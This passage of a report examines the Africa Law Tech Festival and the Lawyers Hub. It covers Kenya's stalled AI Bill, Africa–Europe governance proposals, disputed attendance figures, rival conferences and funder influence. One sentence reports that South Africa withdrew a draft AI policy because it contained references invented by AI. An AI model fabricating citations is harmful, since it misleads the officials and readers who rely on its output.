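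The bill's penalties were largely criminal. Deploying a high-risk system without the required assessment could bring a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison, or both. Breaking the commissioner's ethical guidelines would also be an offence if it led to bias, discrimination or harm. A developer could therefore be prosecuted under guidelines that the commissioner had not yet written when Parliament considered the bill.

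Gichana reported in May that people disagreed on whether Kenya should follow the EU or choose a more flexible system like the UK's or Singapore's. The UK relies on existing regulators in each sector, and Singapore's framework is voluntary. Critics of the bill feared that rigid classes, overlapping licences and broad criminal penalties would hold back a young industry.

The Senate's ICT committee agreed with much of this criticism. It rejected the bill in October because it found the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy, according to *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026). Ngugi thinks the concern has some basis, because many Kenyan AI companies are small startups that adapt open-source tools and cannot afford compliance departments. But the rejection leaves Kenya without a dedicated AI law, and the Data Protection Act of 2019 covers only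 some of the problems.

On 4 December 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the committee had recommended that the full Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for a national policy. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (Mzalendo, 2026), a page on a parliamentary tracking site, lists the bill at the second-reading stage with no recorded vote.

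The prediction was therefore right about the source of the ideas, but European influence has not been enough to get them through the Senate.

### From learning to joint rule-making

The Lawyers Hub again addressed the relationship with Europe in *Africa–Europe Cooperation on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a report it produced with AFD. It launched the report in Nairobi on 12 May 2026 at the Africa Forward Summit, a meeting between France and African countries. TechTrendsKE's *Lawyers Hub Report Tracks Africa's Growing Influence in AI Policy* (2026) lists the French official Clara Chappaz and Bitange Ndemo, a former senior official in Kenya's ICT ministry, among the keynote speakers.

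The report counts about 45 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with working data protection authorities, up from fewer than ten authorities in 2015. These figures support the first half of the 2022 argument, that this kind of regulation had spread, but they are weaker evidence about the cause because the comparison starts three years before the GDPR took effect.

According to the report, this growth has brought African countries little influence over global AI rules. The EU wrote its AI Act without African input. Europeans and North Americans dominate the committees that set technical standards, and richer countries negotiated the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The report puts the initial cost of complying with the EU Act at €193,000 to €330,000 for a provider of a high-risk system, or more than €400,000 with annual maintenance.

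That cost is a serious barrier for a startup that wants European customers. A Nairobi company that sells only in Kenya does not have to pay it unless Kenya adopts similar rules. The figures are therefore also relevant to the AI Bill. The report's own warning about the bill, however, was that its credibility depended on funding the commissioner properly from the first day.

The report makes five proposals:

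1. A regular dialogue on AI regulation between the African Union and the EU, involving their data protection authorities.
2. A $200 million fund, spread over five years, to help African countries govern AI.
3. An agreement between the two unions on AI in elections, ahead of the African elections due in 2027.
4. African participation in the EU's "adequacy" process, which decides whether a country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely from Europe.
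5. A joint AI research consortium with African scientists in charge of the projects.

Gichana describes the change as a move from "passive policy adoption to active co-governance". In 2022, Africans were to visit Europe and learn how its institutions worked. The new proposals would let African regulators join some discussions before Europe makes a decision. A practical explanation for the change is that the AI Act was still a draft in 2022, when learning about it could help African countries prepare. By 2026 it was law, and its costs were easier to see. The change also fits Gillwald's objection in 2023 to adopting trade rules that others had written.

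Even so, the proposals would leave Africa's power far from equal to the EU's. A dialogue does not give the African Union a vote on EU law, and the fund and the research consortium would build expertise without changing who makes the rules. Reforming the adequacy process would go furthest, because African officials would take part in decisions with direct consequences for trade. But the EU would have to agree, and it has little obvious reason to give up control over its own privacy standards.

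Money is another limit. Split evenly among 54 countries, the fund would provide each with about $740,000 a year. This could pay for several specialists in a small data protection authority, but not for a regulator that can test complex AI systems in every important sector. According to AFD's *Defining an alternative path for AI governance in the Global South* (2026), the report identifies implementation as the main challenge and calls on development finance institutions to support research and regulators. AFD is one of these institutions, so the report it supported recommends more of the work AFD does.

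The report also describes how South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, after readers found references in it that AI had invented. More influence abroad would not have prevented that mistake, but better checking could have caught it.

Like the Lawyers Hub, ECDPM, a European think tank on relations with Africa, supports cooperation. Its paper *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* supports a joint framework and stronger African regulators. The paper is more favourable to European law than the Lawyers Hub is, and treats the AI Act as a useful model for assessing how high-risk systems such as biometric identification affect people's rights.

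### The AI questions on the programme

The festival's recorded AI sessions and themes deal mainly with the use of AI in particular fields: surveillance in 2020, trade and elections in 2022, business and trade in 2023, and education in 2024. Several also dealt with democracy, human rights and the lack of legislation. No recorded session was devoted to the risk that advanced AI systems could escape human control or help someone cause a disaster.

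The Lab's publications briefly discuss the subject. The first *Monthly Review* covered a Californian bill that would have required developers of advanced models to assess risks before training and to be able to shut a model down. The 2024 survey mentions the African Union strategy's proposal for an ethics board that could review plans to develop new large-scale AI systems. In both cases, Lawyers Hub reported on other institutions' ideas without developing its own position.

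Kenya's bill had a similar gap. It would have classified AI largely by where people used it, and the Parliament of Kenya's digest of the bill mentions no equivalent to the EU Act's separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Other African organisations have given the subject more attention. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research body, runs an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security and has worked on a paper proposing an African agenda for AI safety.

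## How it compares with other African meetings, and what influence can be shown

The Lawyers Hub promotes the festival as the biggest event of its kind in Africa and credits it with informing public policy. The attendance figures are too imprecise to prove that it is the biggest, and no known account traces a law to a festival session.

### Attendance and the "largest" claim

The claim about the festival's size varies in wording. The Lawyers Hub calls it the largest law and technology conference in Africa in its video library, and the largest gathering of legal and tech professionals on its archive page. A World Economic Forum biography of Bonyo describes it as the largest yearly gathering of digital policy experts, a much wider field that includes government summits and internet governance forums. Kabando repeated the claim that it is Africa's largest law and technology conference in 2023,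 and ICANN's calendar entry for 2026 uses the same sentence as the video library. None of these sources cites an independent count.

The attendance figures come from the organiser, its partners and Bonyo's biographies:

| Period | Attendance | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 1,000 | Over 20 | Stanford Law School |
| 2020 | Over 1,200 | 20 | TheNigeriaLawyer |
| 2021 | Over 7,500 | Not stated | TheNigeriaLawyer |
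| Each year, as of 2023 | Over 2,000 | Over 40 | Research ICT Africa |
| Each year, as of 2024 | 2,500 | Not stated | World Economic Forum |
| All editions before 2025 | Over 11,000 | Over 75 | Lawyers Hub |

These numbers do not fit together well. The first two editions account for 8,700 people (1,200 plus 7,500), so 2,000 a year from 2022 to 2024 would bring the total to 14,700 rather than 11,000. The figures could still all be true, because "11,000+" is a minimum and the Lawyers Hub may not have updated it. The total would have been right at the end of 2022, for example, if about 2,300 people attended that year.

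The 2021 figure matters most because it makes up more than two thirds of the total. HapaKenya's *The Africa Law Tech Festival to take place as from 5-9 July* (2021) gave the expected audience as over 2,000 lawyers and 200 technologists, so the reported turnout was more than three times the forecast. That is possible for a free online event, but the organisers do not explain whether they counted registrations, people who joined a Zoom class, or everyone who listened to a panel on Twitter. Someone who attended four sessions could have been counted once or four times. A profile of the Lawyers Hub by APC, an international network of internet-rights groups, gives an even vaguer figure, stating that the Hub had "impacted" 28,000 "leaders in law and tech" across 41 countries.

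Legaltech Lounge's *Accra Lawtech Hangout 2026* (2026) makes a similar claim, advertising "Africa's largest lawtech hangout" in Ghana, with more than 1,200 attendees over three years. By its own figures, the Africa Law Tech Festival is well ahead of that. Africa Legal, a news site for the profession, has covered another direct competitor, Legal Innovation & Tech Fest Africa, but does not give its attendance. The festival's claim to be the largest is plausible for conferences about law and technology, but unproven.

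The festival is also easy to confuse with the unrelated Africa Tech Festival in Cape Town, a general technology trade event that Informa Tech's *AfricaTech* lists among the company's conferences. Technology Magazine's *Africa Tech Festival 2024* puts the Cape Town event's audience at more than 15,000.

### Other meetings on technology policy

Nairobi alone hosts several conferences on similar subjects. The Kenyan government's Connected Africa Summit is the easiest to compare by size. We Are Tech Africa's *Kenya* (2026) reported more than 1,500 policymakers, innovators and technology leaders from 30 countries at the April 2026 summit. The festival's usual figure is higher, although the summit lasted four days and the festival now usually lasts two.

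| Meeting | Organiser | Main audience | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa Law Tech Festival | Lawyers Hub | Lawyers, judges, regulators, startups | Debate and training on digital law |
| Africa Tech Policy Summit | KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network | Government, civil society, companies, engineers | Common policy on data, AI and internet access |
| Connected Africa Summit | Kenyan government | Officials and technology companies | Digital integration and economic growth |
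| Conference on the State of AI in Africa | CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University | Academics | Research on AI and law |
| Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa | CIPESA | Digital-rights groups, journalists, officials | Free expression and privacy online |
| Digital Rights and Inclusion Forum | Paradigm Initiative, a digital-rights organisation | Digital-rights groups, officials, companies | Digital rights and access |

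KICTANet's summit overlaps most with the festival. *Africa Tech Policy Summit 2026 and 19th Kenya IGF* (2026), a notice from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, lists data governance, AI and the harmonisation of technology policy between countries among the summit's subjects. The summit is newer than the festival, and the May 2026 meeting was only its second, but KICTANet combined that meeting with Kenya's long-running Internet Governance Forum and a school for people new to the subject.

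CIPIT's conference is more academic. *The 2nd Conference on the State of Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Mikioni, 2025) summarises a keynote in which Chijioke Okorie, a law professor, discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Okorie argued that the people responsible for an agent will be legally liable for what it does and could go to prison. The argument is based on company law, under which a court can convict a company's directors even though the company is a separate legal person. Published accounts of the festival seldom explain a speaker's reasoning this fully.

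The two digital-rights forums have more in common with the festival's concert and privacy sessions than with its trade panels. CIPESA taught the 2021 masterclass on virtual courts, so the forums and the festival are not simply competitors.

The festival differs from other African meetings in the number of judges and bar leaders who take part. Two years after the panel of twelve bar leaders, the Judiciary of Kenya reported that Justices Aleem Visram and Caroline Kendagor had joined Lenaola at the 2025 event. Judges decide what a vague data protection law means in a dispute, and bar associations influence what practising lawyers learn, so digital-rights campaigners need both groups if they want to win cases as well as change policy.

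However, lawyers' own organisations have started to cover the same subjects. The Law Society of Kenya chose legal practice in the era of AI as the theme of its August 2026 conference. The programme, *Annual Conference 2026*, lists a Court of Appeal judge as a keynote speaker and Bonyo on a panel with speakers from Microsoft and Amnesty International Kenya. In *LSK Legal Tech & Innovation Week*, the society announced its first technology week for October, with sessions on AI governance, data protection and digital rights. The Pan African Lawyers Union (PALU) also chose AI as the theme of its 2026 conference in Cairo.

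These bodies already have members to invite, so Kenyan lawyers no longer need the festival to learn about AI. The festival is still unusual in bringing them together with startups, regulators and legislators from several countries.

### From a session to a law

The organisers have claimed political influence since at least 2022. The press release in TheNigeriaLawyer credits the first two editions with "a key role" in new technology and in informing African policymaking. AFD's notice for the 2022 conference links the festival to "the development of regulatory frameworks in Africa". In 2025, Silicon Africa wrote that the festival had helped shape digital policy across the continent. None of the three names a law or regulation that changed as a result.

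Showing such an effect would require tracing an idea from a discussion at the festival to a written brief, then to a submission to a government body, and finally to the text of a law. The 2020 drafting groups are the best place to start. Ongeri and Onyando confirm the discussions, and Bonyo mentions the briefs, but neither account names a ministry, parliament or regulator that received the briefs.

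No Kenyan bill, regulation or official consultation is known to cite the festival or its briefs, though records in other countries could include such a citation. Kenya's Startup Bill would have been a natural opportunity for the Lawyers Hub to contribute, since it runs a startup accelerator and the 2023 festival held a session on startup laws. The Senate committee examining the bill invited comments in February 2023. The Parliament of Kenya's report on the bill lists submissions from county governors, manufacturers, a startup association and others, but not from the Lawyers Hub.

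The Lawyers Hub has come closer to influencing policy through its work outside the festival. In 2021 it held a public forum with Kenya's data protection authority on draft regulations under the Data Protection Act, which gave participants direct access to the officials writing the rules. According to the Lawyers Hub's *Data Privacy Day 2022* (2022), participants wanted to cut a certification fee from 250,000 shillings to 25,000 and make registration last longer than a year. They also wanted companies to explain automated decisions well enough for people to give informed consent. But the Lawyers Hub doesn't compare these requests with the regulations that the government later published.

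The clearest submission concerns the Finance Bill of 2024. Clause 63 would have added an exemption to the Data Protection Act for disclosures needed to assess or collect tax. The Lawyers Hub discussed the bill with more than 200 people on 27 May, about three months before that year's festival. Three days later it sent parliament its *Submission of Memoranda to the Departmental Committee on Finance and National Planning* (2024). Its main argument against the clause was that a finance bill should deal with public money, and that parliament should debate changes to privacy law separately.

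On 18 June the finance committee recommended dropping the clause (Sakwa, 2024, *Finance Bill Shakeup*). The Lawyers Hub had asked for this, but so had Kenya's national chamber of commerce, which argued that the tax authority could already get information through court orders (CIO Africa, *Finance Committee Drops Controversial Clause On Data Access*). The committee reportedly worried that the authority might misuse the new power, which is closer to the chamber's point than to the Lawyers Hub's argument about what belongs in a finance bill. President William Ruto then refused to sign the bill after deadly protests, so none of it became law.

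The organisation's lobbying can move far from a festival brief, as the same submission shows. The 2020 tax group wanted to stop large data companies from shifting their profits abroad. The 2024 bill would have taxed foreign online businesses on an assumed profit of 20% of turnover. A foreign company with 100 million shillings in Kenyan sales would have paid tax on 20 million, even in a year when it made a loss. The Lawyers Hub considered this unfair to companies with low margins and asked for a tax on actual net profit.

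That would be fairer to a company that really is losing money. But it would also make profit-shifting easier, because a multinational can move profits between countries more easily than it can move its Kenyan customers. The Lawyers Hub also opposed a 20% withholding tax on foreign sellers' income from digital platforms, and suggested cutting it to 3% or 4% if it was not removed. It also asked the government to find out which of two international tax models would raise more from foreign companies, so it was not simply arguing for lower taxes.

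The festival is more likely to have influenced policy through Bonyo's own work than through the briefs. According to a speaker biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, she supported the drafting of the African Union's Data Policy Framework in 2021 and worked on the legal drafting of the AfCFTA's digital trade protocol. She also developed an alternative digital identity bill for Kenya through policy hackathons around the country. But she did this work as a consultant and campaigner, and the biography does not connect any clause in these texts to a festival session.

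### Funders and independence

The strongest argument for the festival's funding model is that it widens access. Registration was free in 2021, according to HapaKenya, so a young lawyer in a small town could take classes that would otherwise require a trip to Nairobi and perhaps a conference fee. Free registration means someone else has to pay, and most of the funders named over the years are foreign foundations, aid agencies and technology organisations.

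Some of these funders also help run the programme. Bonyo and one representative each from Mozilla, GIZ and Co-Develop gave the welcome in 2023. Co-Develop's representative was Robert Karanja, who had spoken for Omidyar Network a year earlier. According to Kabando, GIZ also led a masterclass on what businesses expected from the AfCFTA's digital trade protocol.

Companies have taught sessions too. Besides Safaricom's masterclass, Bonyo's 2021 invitation offered one by Twitter. Content moderation was one of that year's main subjects, and any rules on it would have applied to Twitter. A company can explain its own systems better than an outsider can, which helps lawyers who may have to draft or interpret such rules. But it also has an obvious reason to present strict rules as impractical.

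Whether this money changes what the festival discusses can only be inferred, and no known account describes a sponsor choosing or blocking a speaker. The 2022 theme, a dialogue with Europe, suited AFD, which hosted part of it in Paris and later co-produced the 2026 report on African–European cooperation. But the next two themes, the free trade area in 2023 and education in 2024, closely followed the African Union's own. The sponsors also want different things. Open Society Foundations taught lawyers how to take data rights to court, which could be expensive for technology companies. Hlomani raised the public's distrust of institutions at a workshop on digital public infrastructure that Co-Develop co-hosted.

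Indirect influence by funders is harder to rule out, because an organiser who needs the same funders next year may avoid subjects that would embarrass them, and there is no record of sessions that were never held. The 2024 tax submission would have helped foreign technology companies, some of which have supported the festival or taught at it. This does not show that the companies influenced the submission, since the Lawyers Hub gave its own reasons and also criticised taxes on local businesses.

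Harvard Kennedy School lists Bonyo as the founder of Bonyo Law, a technology law firm with clients in Africa and elsewhere. Some of those clients may have a stake in the rules she helps governments write, though many lawyers combine private practice with policy work.

The Law Society's technology week is more open about what sponsors get. Its price list includes a 15-minute keynote for five million shillings, and the right to lead a panel and name a track, such as "Governance & Policy", for three million. Selling speaking time makes the programme less independent, but delegates can at least find out which speeches a sponsor has paid for. The Lawyers Hub could go further by publishing what each partner contributes and who proposed each session.
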